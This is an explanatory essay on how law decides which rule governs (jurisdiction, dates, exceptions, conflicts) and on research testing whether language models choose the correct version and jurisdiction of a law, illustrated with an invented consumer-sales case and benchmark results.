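# Can language models work out which rule governs? Jurisdiction, dates, exceptions and conflicts between rules

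## How law settles which rule applies

The governing rule is the rule that decides a case. Finding it means settling whose law applies, which version was in force, whether it covers the people and things involved, whether an exception displaces it, and whether another rule takes priority. Lawyers often take these steps without noticing because most disputes are local and recent, but the steps can decide who wins when a purchase crosses a border or a claim concerns events that came before a change in the law.

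Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help lawyers, officials and the public with legal questions. A model can explain a rule correctly and still give the wrong answer because the rule belongs to another country or came into force too late to apply. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) begins its account of what an AI judge would have to master with choosing the correct body of law. The paper sets out what judging requires and does not test any models.

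An invented case contains all the steps. Ilse lives in Sudland. In March 2022 she orders an espresso machine from Kaffa, a web shop in neighbouring Norland, and it arrives the same week. In September 2024, thirty months later, the machine stops working. Kaffa refuses to repair it, and in May 2025 Ilse sues in a Sudland court. Four provisions might matter:

- Norland's sales law makes a seller liable for defects that appear within two years of delivery.
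- Sudland's Civil Code, which covers sales of every kind, sets the period at one year.
- Sudland's Consumer Sales Act, which covers sales to consumers, set it at three years until parliament cut it to two, with effect from 1 January 2025.
- A separate section of that Act exempts sellers with fewer than ten employees, which leaves their sales under the Civil Code.

### Place, time and category

A scope condition limits where, when, and to whom or what a rule applies. Some limits depend on place or person. A city's parking rules bind anyone who drives in that city, while a duty of military service may still bind a citizen who is abroad. Other limits depend on time. A shop that sold fireworks in June did not break a ban that began in July. Others depend on how a person or thing is classified. A helmet rule for motorcycles does not apply to bicycles, but someone has to decide whether it applies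 to electric scooters.

Category is harder to determine than it looks because the facts rarely include the legal label. As Linna and Linna point out, a consumer protection law can be applied only after someone has worked out the legal status of the parties, which matching keywords will not do. Ilse never describes herself as a consumer, but she counts as one because she bought the machine for her own kitchen. If evidence at trial showed that she had bought it for a café she runs, the Consumer Sales Act would no longer cover the sale.

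### Whose law

Court jurisdiction is the power of a court to hear a case. It does not settle which law the court will use: a Sudland court can hear Ilse's claim and decide it under Norland law. That takes a choice-of-law rule, a rule that determines which jurisdiction's law decides a case connected with more than one. (A jurisdiction, without the word "court" in front of it, is a country, state or other territory with its own body of law.)

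*Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008, EUR-Lex), which lawyers call Rome I, contains the European Union's choice-of-law rules for contracts. Suppose Sudland applies the same rules. The parties to a contract may choose which law governs it. If they have not, the law of the country where the seller habitually resides normally governs a sale of goods. In Ilse's case, that would be Norland's law.

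For consumer contracts, the law of the consumer's own country governs instead if the seller does business there, or directs its business there by any means, and the contract falls within that business. A clause in Kaffa's terms choosing Norland law would change little, because it cannot take away protections that the consumer's home law does not allow contracts to remove.

The answer then depends largely on the word "directs". Under the preamble to Rome I, it is not enough that people in the consumer's country can open a website, and the site's language and currency are irrelevant. It does matter whether the site solicits orders at a distance and whether the consumer placed one. Kaffa advertises in Sudland and offers delivery there, so Sudland law governs. The consumer rule also has exceptions. For example, a hotel stay abroad falls under the ordinary rules because the service is supplied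 entirely outside the guest's country.

### Which version of the law

Non-retroactivity is the principle that courts normally judge an event by the law in force when it happened. The principle is strictest in criminal law, where an act is an offence only if the law defined it as one at the time. In other areas of law, it is a starting point with exceptions.

American courts take their method for deciding whether a new statute applies to past conduct from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf quit her job at a Texas plastic-bag plant in January 1986 after a colleague harassed her. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which created a right to compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. The Court refused to apply the new remedy to her case.

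Under its method, a judge first checks whether Congress expressly said what period the statute covers. If Congress did not, the judge considers whether the new provision would impair rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If so, the judge presumes that the provision does not govern.

Much new law still applies to past events under this method. Changes in procedure often apply to lawsuits over earlier conduct, as do changes in court jurisdiction and in remedies that concern the future, such as injunctions. The Court treated parts of the same section differently. The new right to a jury was procedural and would ordinarily have applied to later trials, but Congress had tied it to the damages. The Court found that the punitive damages were "clearly on the other side of the line".

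Chinese courts apply other exceptions, which a reader who knows only the general principle would miss. When the Civil Code took effect in January 2021, the old law still governed earlier facts, but the Code governed facts that continued past that date (Conventus Law, 2021). For the company law of 2024, China Briefing's *China Issues Judicial Interpretations on the New Company Law's Applicability* lists retroactive rules for provisions that are more favourable, are wholly new, or spell out older law in more detail.

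Legislators can also include a transitional provision, a clause that specifies which events fall under the old law and which under the new. The EU's 2024 directive on repair has one. The text from the Council of the European Union extends a seller's liability period by twelve months when the seller repairs a faulty product, except under sales contracts concluded before a cut-off date. *Right to repair*, a guide from the Slovenian chamber of commerce GZS, gives that date as 31 July 2026. Because the date of sale determines which law applies, someone who bought a washing machine in June 2026 gets no extra year from the directive, even if the seller repaired it that September.

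By then the directive had been in force for two years. De Martim (2026) stresses in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that a law may enter into force on one date and produce its effects on another, so "when did this law start?" can have two correct answers.

Sudland's parliament wrote a similar clause that applies the two-year period only to contracts made on or after 1 January 2025, so Ilse keeps her three years. Without the clause, a judge reasoning as in *Landgraf* would probably reach the same result, because the shorter period would wipe out a claim she already had when the machine failed. If parliament had instead applied the two-year period to every lawsuit filed on or after that date, she would lose.

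### Outside the rule, or inside it and exempt

An exception is a condition that stops an otherwise applicable rule from having its effect. For example, a museum charges its visitors but admits children under six free. A man walking past owes nothing because he isn't a visitor, while a five-year-old in the entrance hall is a visitor whose charge is removed by an exception. This difference matters when someone disputes the facts.

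*Cunningham v. Cornell University*, which the US Supreme Court decided in April 2025, shows how law settles whether a rule or its exception applies. A federal statute bars those who run a retirement plan from having it deal with "parties in interest", which include any firm that already provides the plan with services. Another section exempts necessary services at a reasonable price. Employees sued Cornell over its plans' record-keeping contracts, and the lower courts dismissed that claim because the employees had not adequately alleged that the exemption did not apply.

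The Supreme Court reversed. As Ronald Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation* (2025), the employees need only point to a forbidden transaction, and whoever relies on an exemption must plead and prove it. Otherwise plaintiffs would have to address 21 exemptions in the statute and hundreds more in regulations, according to Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case*. The Federalist Society's summary adds the practical reason that the defendant often holds the relevant facts.

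The ruling depends heavily on the statute's layout, which puts the prohibition in one section and the exemptions in another. Drafters can often put the same limit in either place. "Sellers with ten or more employees are liable for three years" and "Sellers are liable for three years; this does not apply to sellers with fewer than ten employees" cover the same shops. But Ilse would normally have to prove Kaffa's size under the first wording, and Kaffa would have to prove it under the second.

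Suppose Kaffa's website shows nine staff, a former employee remembers three more, and Kaffa produces no payroll records, so nobody has proved the number. Sudland's Act puts the exemption in its own section, and Sudland's courts follow the approach in *Cunningham*, so the lack of proof counts against Kaffa and it cannot rely on the exemption.

Other countries may allocate the burden of proof differently. Linna and Linna note that these rules are often unwritten and that some systems relax them for weaker parties such as consumers. Under Rome I, the law that governs the contract also determines who must prove what, so applying the wrong country's law can also lead to a mistake about the exemption.

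### When more than one rule fits

Sometimes two rules survive all of these checks. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, defines a conflict as a case in which two norms, both valid and applicable, "point to incompatible decisions". Lawyers have three traditional tie-breakers, the priority maxims, which *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* sets out together:

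- **The specific beats the general (*lex specialis*).** A town has a speed limit of 50 and a limit of 30 outside schools; outside a school, 30 applies. Trans-Lex's *Lex specialis-Principle* (2020) gives the reason: if the general rule always won, the specific one would never apply to anything.
- **The later beats the earlier (*lex posterior*).** A 2010 act sets the fee for a passport at 40 and a 2020 act sets it at 60, without repealing the older act. The fee is 60. Linna and Linna add that the maxim holds only where the two laws have the same scope.
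- **The higher beats the lower (*lex superior*).** A city permits what a national statute forbids, and the statute prevails. China has written a version of this into the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as China Daily publishes it: when national law arrives on a matter that local regulations already cover, local provisions that contravene it are void.

The maxims can conflict, for example when a newer law is general and an older one is specific. Ilse's case is easier. The Civil Code's one-year period covers every sale, while the Consumer Sales Act's three-year period covers only sales to consumers, so the Act prevails as the more specific law.

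Real statutes are rarely this separate. Linna and Linna describe how legislators shorten statutes by having a special law incorporate parts of a general one, sometimes with changes and sometimes "where applicable". The reader then has to work out which parts of the general law still apply.

### What each mistake costs

Ilse should win because her machine failed after thirty months, within the three years. A single mistake at any step is enough to reverse that result.

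| Step | Correct answer | Mistake | Period after the mistake | Ilse's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Sudland law, because Kaffa directs its business there | Norland law, as the seller's home | Two years | Fails |
| Time | The Act before its amendment | The Act as it reads on the day of the lawsuit | Two years | Fails |
| Category | Ilse is a consumer | Ilse is a business buyer | Two years | Fails |
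| Exception | Kaffa must prove that it is small, and has not | Ilse must prove that Kaffa is not small | One year | Fails |
| Priority | The Act prevails over the Civil Code | The Civil Code applies as the basic law of sales | One year | Fails |

The steps affect one another. If Ilse were a business buyer, she would also lose the consumer rule in the choice-of-law step, and Norland's two years would apply instead of Sudland's one. Faulty reasoning can also lead to the right answer. If Kaffa had produced a payroll with six names on it, the claim would rightly fail, and an adviser who had used Norland law by mistake would still have predicted the outcome.

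### Language models and how researchers test them

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a piece of text. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts a large collection of writing well. This training text may include several versions of a statute, possibly undated, along with years of commentary on each. It excludes anything published after the developers stopped collecting it.

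The prompt is everything the model receives with a request: the question, the facts, any instructions and any legal texts. Linna and Linna note that small differences in wording can change the answer. Whether the prompt includes the law matters even more. A model given both versions of the Consumer Sales Act and the transitional provision has to read them correctly, while a model given only Ilse's story must also recall that the amendment exists. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write, and higher settings take longer and cost more money.

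Retrieval means searching a collection of texts and giving the results to the model with the question. The usual method ranks passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question. De Martim argues that this is the wrong test for law, where a passage must have been in force on a particular date. The two versions of Sudland's Act differ by a single word, so they would score almost alike. Amending acts are harder to find this way because they typically state only the changed words, and "For 'three years' substitute 'two years'" bears little resemblance to a question about a broken espresso machine. De Martim argues from legal theory and does not compare existing systems experimentally, so the paper identifies a likely weakness but does not measure how often that weakness causes errors.

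Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It needs a point of comparison. A coin toss gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and if 95 of 100 contracts are lawful, a program that approves all of them is 95% accurate but finds no violations.

For that reason many studies report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the system's findings that are right) with recall (the share of the right findings that it made). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose a set of contracts contains twelve unlawful clauses, and a program flags ten clauses as unlawful, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. Researchers can't tell from either score whether the program chose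 the right rule unless they also graded the steps.

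## Four views of what models can do

Suppose a model reads Ilse's story and answers that her claim fails because Sudland gives buyers two years. The model has applied today's version of the Consumer Sales Act, which is the wrong version for her claim. Researchers explain such mistakes in different ways, and each explanation suggests a different fix. The model may have been able to find the right version but not looked for it. It may have made an error in a long chain of steps. Language models may be the wrong tool for applying rules, even if they read the rules well. Or choosing the rule may require legal judgement that nobody can reduce to a procedure.

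Most people who hold these views drew them from one kind of task in one area of law, and they usually say so.

### Models have the knowledge but do not use it

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between versions of a statute. They used Chinese civil judgments from the years after the Civil Code replaced several older laws, and found that models tend to apply the Code to cases that the older laws govern. Their explanation is that the models have the abilities they need but do not use them.

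They argue by elimination. The task requires instruction-following, legal knowledge, and reasoning from the facts to a conclusion. Models evidently follow the instructions, since they return legal provisions when asked and do well when the new law governs. They usually identify which statute a provision comes from and correctly answer most abstract questions about when new law reaches back to earlier events, so a lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. Weak reasoning also seems an unlikely cause, because the models with the best scores on general reasoning tests don't, by default, do best on this task.

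The remaining explanation is what Huang and colleagues call a "domain-specific reasoning policy", meaning the way a model habitually uses facts and rules to choose a version of the statute. They suspect that models settle on the newer, more familiar law without checking whether it applies. To test this, they added a reminder to the prompt to consider when the events happened and whether the law is retroactive. The reminder contained neither the answer nor a rule for finding it, so any improvement would suggest that the models already had the ability. Most models improved, and general reasoning scores became a better guide to which models would do well. Huang and colleagues therefore want developers to give training in weighing competing versions priority over teaching models more law.

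On this view, the model that failed Ilse could have explained, if asked, that courts normally judge a sale by the law in force at the time, but it did not identify the date of the sale as an issue.

Some ignorance could still go undetected, because identifying which of two statutes a passage comes from is easier than recalling the passage unaided. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to how models handle time in Chinese civil law. They suggest that models may have similar habits about jurisdictions, but leave that to future research, along with whether a particular training method creates the habit.

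### Long chains of steps fail, and better models fail less

One mistake was enough to defeat Ilse's claim, and the risk of making one grows with the number of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete five steps without a mistake about 77% of the time, and ten steps about 60% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, those figures rise to 95% and 90%. A model can therefore look competent at every step and still fail on many cases. A small improvement at each step removes most of those failures.

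*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what property people who go bankrupt in the United States may keep. The model must first determine which states' exemption laws are available, which depends on where the debtor lived in the 730 days before filing. It then matches each possession to the exemptions that could protect it, applies the dollar limits, and divides those limits among the possessions to protect as much as possible. Choosing the wrong state at the start can make every later step wrong. Servantez and colleagues conclude that errors carried from one step to the next are a dominant factor in failures on such tasks.

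They do not predict that the failures will disappear. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Giving a model the correct answer to an earlier step also sometimes made its final answer worse, which the simple arithmetic above cannot explain. Servantez and colleagues suspect that developers train reasoning models to work through a problem from start to finish, so a half-solved problem can lead them to make mistakes.

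The optimistic forecast comes from an older paper, *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023), which tested four successive OpenAI models on US tax questions. Nay and colleagues generated the facts at random so that no model could have seen the answers. Each model did better than the one before. Asking for written-out reasoning helped GPT-4, the strongest model, but did not consistently help the others. Nay and colleagues took this as a sign that a model needs a certain level of general ability before extra reasoning helps.

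They expected the trend to matter beyond tax, because finding the relevant law and applying it to facts is central to all legal work. They raised the possibility of superhuman legal skill, but wrote that GPT-4 fell short of a professional tax lawyer and that clear-cut questions are only a small part of legal practice. Their questions all concerned US tax law, so the models never had to decide which country's law applied.

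Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, worked on both papers, but each contains only part of this view. Servantez and colleagues trace failures to long chains, and Nay and colleagues forecast progress. More recently, in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a choice-of-law problem that researchers had earlier put to 61 US federal judges, and the model made no errors. This result fits the forecast, but success on one problem is little evidence about longer chains.

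### Models should write the rules down and a solver should apply them

A solver is a conventional program that computes what follows from formally written rules and facts. Using one for law is an old idea. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) cites as predecessors a 1986 program for the British Nationality Act and Catala, a programming language for legislation. People have always had to write the rules out by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models might take over much of that work.

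Two of the three, Holzenberger and Van Durme, had already argued in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) for breaking the problem up. Earlier researchers had asked models in a single step whether a statute applied to a case, and the models did little better than chance. The 2021 paper split the question into four smaller language tasks, using a structure borrowed from programs in the logic language Prolog. Models did better with the added structure, and researchers could see more precisely where the models went wrong.

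Jurayj and colleagues go further and have a solver compute the answer from a program the model writes. Mistakes on a tax return cost money, so they want an adviser that recognises when it is too uncertain to answer and shows how it reached its result. If the program does not run, the system treats this as a refusal and the taxpayer goes to a human expert. If it does run, an auditor can trace the answer through the rules that produced it. A model's written reasoning, by contrast, may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

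They concede that expecting people to translate whole legal codes by hand is "a constraining assumption". They hope models will improve enough to do most of the translating, until "entire legal systems could be distilled into programmatic logic".

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, make the case from a different kind of rule. All three belong to Aethis, a company that develops a system of this type and is piloting it in UK immigration work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They discuss exception chains, in which a rule has an exception that itself has an exception, and so on. They argue that a model tends to focus on the main requirement an applicant has failed and to discount an exemption that would have been enough on its own. A solver evaluates every route separately, so failing one does not affect the others.

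They also argue that a provider can change a model without changing its name, so a system that passed a test in March may behave differently in April. A regulator can certify a fixed set of written rules but has no good way to certify something that changes without notice. With written rules, people still have to deal with uncertainty about what the law means, but they do so once, when they write and test the rules, rather than in every decision.

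Simpson and colleagues' system has to find the legal texts, turn them into formal rules, and execute those rules with a solver. Their guarantee covers only the execution. They call writing the rules the bottleneck, and they check the rules against test cases that legal experts supply. They also accept that current models handle simpler eligibility rules well. If the system contained only today's version of Sudland's Act, it would reject Ilse's claim every time, so someone must first add the older version and the transitional provision.

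### Choosing the rule can take judgement

Linna and Linna start from the work of a judge and describe interpretation as building a persuasive argument from accepted sources of law, which they distinguish from deduction. Some of their examples concern the choice of rule. Choice-of-law rules often depend on where a person habitually resides or where damage occurred, and judges have some discretion in deciding these questions. A traditional maxim tells judges to read exceptions narrowly, but its force is doubtful when the exception exists to protect the weaker party. Linna and Linna think including maxims in a prompt can help, but that maxims are not enough to decide cases, partly because their strength varies between legal systems.

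A judge also needs some facts to know which law applies, but the law determines which facts matter. Suppose Ilse makes coffee for her family during the week and sells it at a market on Saturdays. The Act's definition of a consumer may not specify which use counts. The judge still has to decide the case, because a court cannot refuse to rule on the ground that the law is unclear.

For small consumer claims, Linna and Linna sketch a system in which a language model extracts the facts and a rule-based program applies the law. The program applies the priority maxims using labels that record each rule's date, jurisdiction and specificity. Ambiguous cases go to a person. Linna and Linna want courts to start with simple cases and hope that new methods will eventually allow more complex ones.

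Legal theorists call a decision-maker a formalist if it follows the rules strictly, and a realist if it also responds to fairness or sympathy. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor there, calls the AI in one of his experiments a formalist because it followed the law and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes an earlier study in which Posner and Saran wrote that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

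This only partly supports the case for judgement. A judge may have good reason to depart from the governing rule even when everyone agrees which rule that is. In their 2026 experiment, Posner and Saran compare each choice-of-law decision with a legally correct outcome, so they treat at least that problem as having an answer.

### How far the views fit together

Each of these views could be at least partly right. A model might need a reminder to check which version applies, and strong reasoning to finish the check. That would reconcile Huang and colleagues with those who expect progress from better models. Jurayj and colleagues depend on such progress because they want models to do the translating.

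It is harder to say what a solver would add if models became very reliable. Simpson and colleagues report that newer models fail less often on their tests, but argue that a model that matches the solver today may stop matching it after the next unannounced update. Their argument is about consistency, so it would hold even if the model were slightly more accurate.

Supporters of solvers and supporters of judgement partly agree. Simpson and colleagues do not promise that their formal rules capture what the legislature meant, and Linna and Linna accept formal rules for simple claims. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the law is simple enough for formal rules.

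The tests used to argue for better models and for solvers reveal little about the cases in which Linna and Linna expect programs to struggle. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions with subjective standards such as "reasonably necessary". Jurayj and colleagues used tax statutes that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. Both choices make answers easier to grade, but they also remove those cases.

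### Where they part

The evidence has to settle seven disagreements:

- **Is the knowledge missing or unused?** If a model has the knowledge, a reminder should help; if not, someone must supply the law. Neither may be enough for a weak model. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, found that GPT-3 knew the real tax statutes imperfectly and also did poorly on simple statutes that they had invented.
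- **Can models keep jurisdictions apart?** GPT-5's success shows that a model can solve a choice-of-law problem when someone poses it as one. A user like Ilse may not mention that the country matters, and the model must then notice the issue and avoid mixing two countries' rules.
- **Do better models overcome long chains, or only fail further along?** Simpson and colleagues cite research on planning puzzles in which a reasoning model still failed, but on harder problems than its predecessors. If law follows that pattern, progress will look complete on any test with short enough cases.
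- **Are nested exceptions a special difficulty?** They may simply add steps, in which case general progress should take care of them. Simpson and colleagues describe a more specific fault, in which a model neglects a valid exemption.
- **Does the verdict depend on the rule supplied?** Most of these arguments assume that a model given a rule will use it. A compliance checker, a system that judges whether a document, action or data use satisfies a set of rules, might instead react to whether the conduct looks bad. Replacing the rule with one that does not apply would expose this, because the verdict should change.
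- **Does formal translation help?** A solver removes mistakes in applying rules, but translation introduces mistakes of its own. Which effect is larger may depend on the model and on whether people have already written the rules out.
- **Do conflicts between rules have determinate answers?** A program can apply a maxim once someone has decided which maxim takes precedence. If competent lawyers would disagree about that, a benchmark with one correct answer measures agreement with whoever wrote it.

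## Old law or new law: is the knowledge missing or unused?

When China's Civil Code took effect in January 2021, it replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and several other subjects. Judges still need the old statutes because lawsuits can reach court years after the events they concern. A court deciding in 2023 whether a 2016 guarantee is binding will usually apply the repealed law.

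Huang and colleagues base their argument on TALD-Bench, a test containing 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2022 and 2024. In half of them the court applied the Civil Code (new-law cases), and in the other half the older statutes (old-law cases). Huang and colleagues chose the even split, so it does not show how often each kind comes up. They give the model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, leave out the court's reasoning, and ask which provisions apply. The provisions that the court cited count as the right answer.

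The score is the number of provisions the model cites in the correct version, divided by the number of different provisions across the court's and the model's lists. Suppose a court decides a dispute over a mortgaged flat under two old provisions, one in the Contract Law on repaying the loan and one in the Property Law on the mortgage. The model cites the right Contract Law provision, takes the mortgage rule from the Civil Code, and adds an irrelevant provision on inheritance. The two lists contain three different provisions, counting both versions of the mortgage rule as one, and the model has one right, so it scores 1/3. If it had taken both rules from the Civil Code and added nothing, it would have scored zero, even if the Code had copied both word for word.

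### The preference for newer law

The main test covered nine models, all with reasoning switched on, in four runs of 100 new-law and 100 old-law cases. Every model scored more than 0.70 when the Civil Code governed, but none reached 0.25 when the older statutes did. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best on new-law cases, with 0.84, but scored 0.14 on old-law ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 on new-law cases and 0.01 on old-law ones. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap, at 0.70 and 0.24. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for legal work, did no better than the general models, at 0.80 and 0.09.

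The high new-law scores show that the models could find the relevant rules from the facts of a Chinese judgment. Huang and colleagues then sorted the errors by type, giving each case equal weight however many laws it involved. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The reverse error made up at most 14% of any model's errors.

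Newer models do better, though the gap remains. In a supplementary test without any special instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored up to 0.32 on old-law cases and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 0.41. Part of this improvement may come from citing old law more often in general. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.03 on old-law cases and 0.80 on new-law cases; at its second-highest reasoning setting, it scored 0.36 and 0.61. The old-law gain is larger than the new-law loss, so the model probably became better at telling the cases apart, but it also began to miss new-law provisions it had previously found.

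### What models know when asked directly

To find out whether the errors came from missing knowledge, Huang and colleagues wrote two short multiple-choice tests. One has 50 questions, each of which shows the text of a provision and asks whether it comes from the Civil Code or from the older statute on the same subject. For example, the Code lets a dead sibling's children inherit in that sibling's place, while the old Succession Law gave this right only to the descendants of a dead child. The nine models got between 88% and 100% of the questions right.

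The other test has 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition. One concerns a contract that the parties signed before the Code took effect and were still performing afterwards. If the dispute is about the later performance, the Code applies. All the models scored above 80%.

Guessing would score 50% on either test, so these are good results, but the tests are easier than the cases in two ways. Their questions make clear that the issue is old versus new law, which a model may overlook in a case. They also include the fact that matters without others to confuse it with. A judgment about an unpaid loan may mention the dates of the contract, the guarantee, the missed payment and the lawsuit, and the model has to work out which date counts. A model could know every rule in the 16 questions and still be unable to do this.

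General reasoning ability did not predict success well either. Huang and colleagues compared old-law scores with published results on GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The Spearman correlations, which would be 1 if the rankings agreed completely and 0 if they were unrelated, were between 0.15 and 0.19.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 across its effort settings, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 0.13 and 0.15. GPT-5.4 did improve, from 0.02 with no reasoning to 0.24 at high effort. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, did worse with reasoning. The version that answers directly scored 0.29, the best default score among the models in the main study, while the version that reasons first scored 0.02. Huang and colleagues report no new-law score for the direct version,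 so it may have scored higher only because it cites old statutes more often.

### What a reminder changes

The main evidence that models leave knowledge unused comes from two hints. The weak hint only reminds the model about timing and retroactivity. The strong hint adds to this a summary of the rules: new provisions do not apply retroactively unless they better protect people's rights or fill a gap in the old law, and judges may use some of the Code's more detailed provisions in their reasoning.

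Huang and colleagues tried both hints on old-law cases, with these scores:

| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, medium effort | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
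| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| LegalOne-8B, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct answer | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct answer | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Gemini's score rose from 0.13 to 0.50 with the weak hint, which contains no legal rule. The strong hint contains the rules but added almost nothing for Gemini, GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-235B. Both results are what one would expect if these models already had the rules but were not applying them.

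The hints worked mainly when the model also reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.30 from the weak hint with reasoning on and 0.02 with it off. This probably explains why the correlation with general reasoning scores rose to between 0.46 and 0.76 with hints. Huang and colleagues calculated that correlation from only 10 to 13 model settings, and many of these were the same model with reasoning on and off.

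Claude Opus 4.6 fits the explanation poorly. It did well on both knowledge tests and found the right provisions in new-law cases, but its score reached only 0.16 even with the strong hint. Its results also varied widely from run to run at some settings. Either it cites the Code so habitually that a reminder doesn't stop it, or it has trouble applying the rules even when it tries. The scores do not show which explanation is right.

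The other models still lost about half the available score or more. Some of that loss may come from the wording of the task, which requires a model to name the old articles. A model that correctly chose the Contract Law but remembered the wrong article number would get no credit. Huang and colleagues sort errors by type only for the test without hints, so it is unclear how often this happened.

A larger gap in the design is that Huang and colleagues tried the hints only on old-law cases. A reminder about retroactivity could make a model cite old statutes more often whether or not they govern, and its score would still improve on a test where old law is always right. The trade-off in GPT-5.6 Luna's scores shows why this matters. Running the same hints on new-law cases would show whether the reminder has this effect.

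### Measuring uncertainty

Huang and colleagues suspect that the hints work by making models reconsider a choice they would otherwise make too quickly. They looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities, and is calculated as H = −Σ p × ln p, where p is the probability of each token. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, about 0.20 when two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and about 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%.

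Huang and colleagues took four models that they could run on their own computers and averaged the entropy at points where the reasoning named a law or used a phrase about timing, such as "entry into force". Entropy and scores rose with both hints in all four models. In Qwen3-30B, entropy rose from 0.32 without a hint to 0.46 with the strong one, while the score rose from 0.02 to 0.45.

This fits their suspicion but is weak evidence for it. A model that has just been reminded about retroactivity will probably write about more laws and dates, and because such passages can be phrased in many ways, that alone could raise the entropy. In Qwen3-235B, entropy rose slightly between the weak and the strong hint without any improvement in the score, which stayed at 0.52. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure how many legal alternatives a model considers, and that they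 have not shown that greater uncertainty causes the better answers.

### Recognising a law and reciting it

Tests of recall give a less flattering picture of what models know than the multiple-choice tests do.

For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected every available version of China's 306 national statutes, 424 versions in total. They tested ten models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, models had to give the article number of a provision. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, was correct 58.8% of the time. Many Chinese articles have numbered paragraphs, and when models also had to identify the paragraph, average accuracy fell to about a third of the article-level figure.

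Asking for article numbers is a harsh test, since a good lawyer may know a rule well and still have to look up its number. The errors in content are more serious. Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models often cited provisions that were no longer law or had never existed. DeepSeek-R1 confused versions of the law and mixed in text from unrelated articles, among other mistakes.

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite articles as they stood at a particular time. Law students picked provisions that had changed significantly across 13 versions of China's criminal and procedural laws, from 2000 to 2025. The ROUGE-L score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the true text the model reproduces in the right order. Among the models that worked from memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with 63, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 20. DeepSeek-V3.2 was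 also one of the nine models that did so well on Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so it can evidently recognise a version that it cannot recite.

This gap remains in later models. Gemini-3-Flash came first overall on the Chinese benchmark in *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), but it too had difficulty recalling precise time-related details of statutes.

So "present but unused" describes models' knowledge of the general rules about old and new law better than their knowledge of the old laws themselves. After a reminder, a model might remember that the 2016 guarantee falls under the old Security Law but still misstate what that law required.

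### New law, or familiar law?

In the Chinese cases, the newer law was also the more familiar one. The Code had been in force for years when developers trained these models, and lawyers had written a great deal about it. The models might therefore favour whichever law their training data covered best, regardless of its date.

Fan and colleagues' results support this. The models they tested recited the versions from 2021 and 2022 best, close to the end of their training data, and did worse on both older and newer versions.

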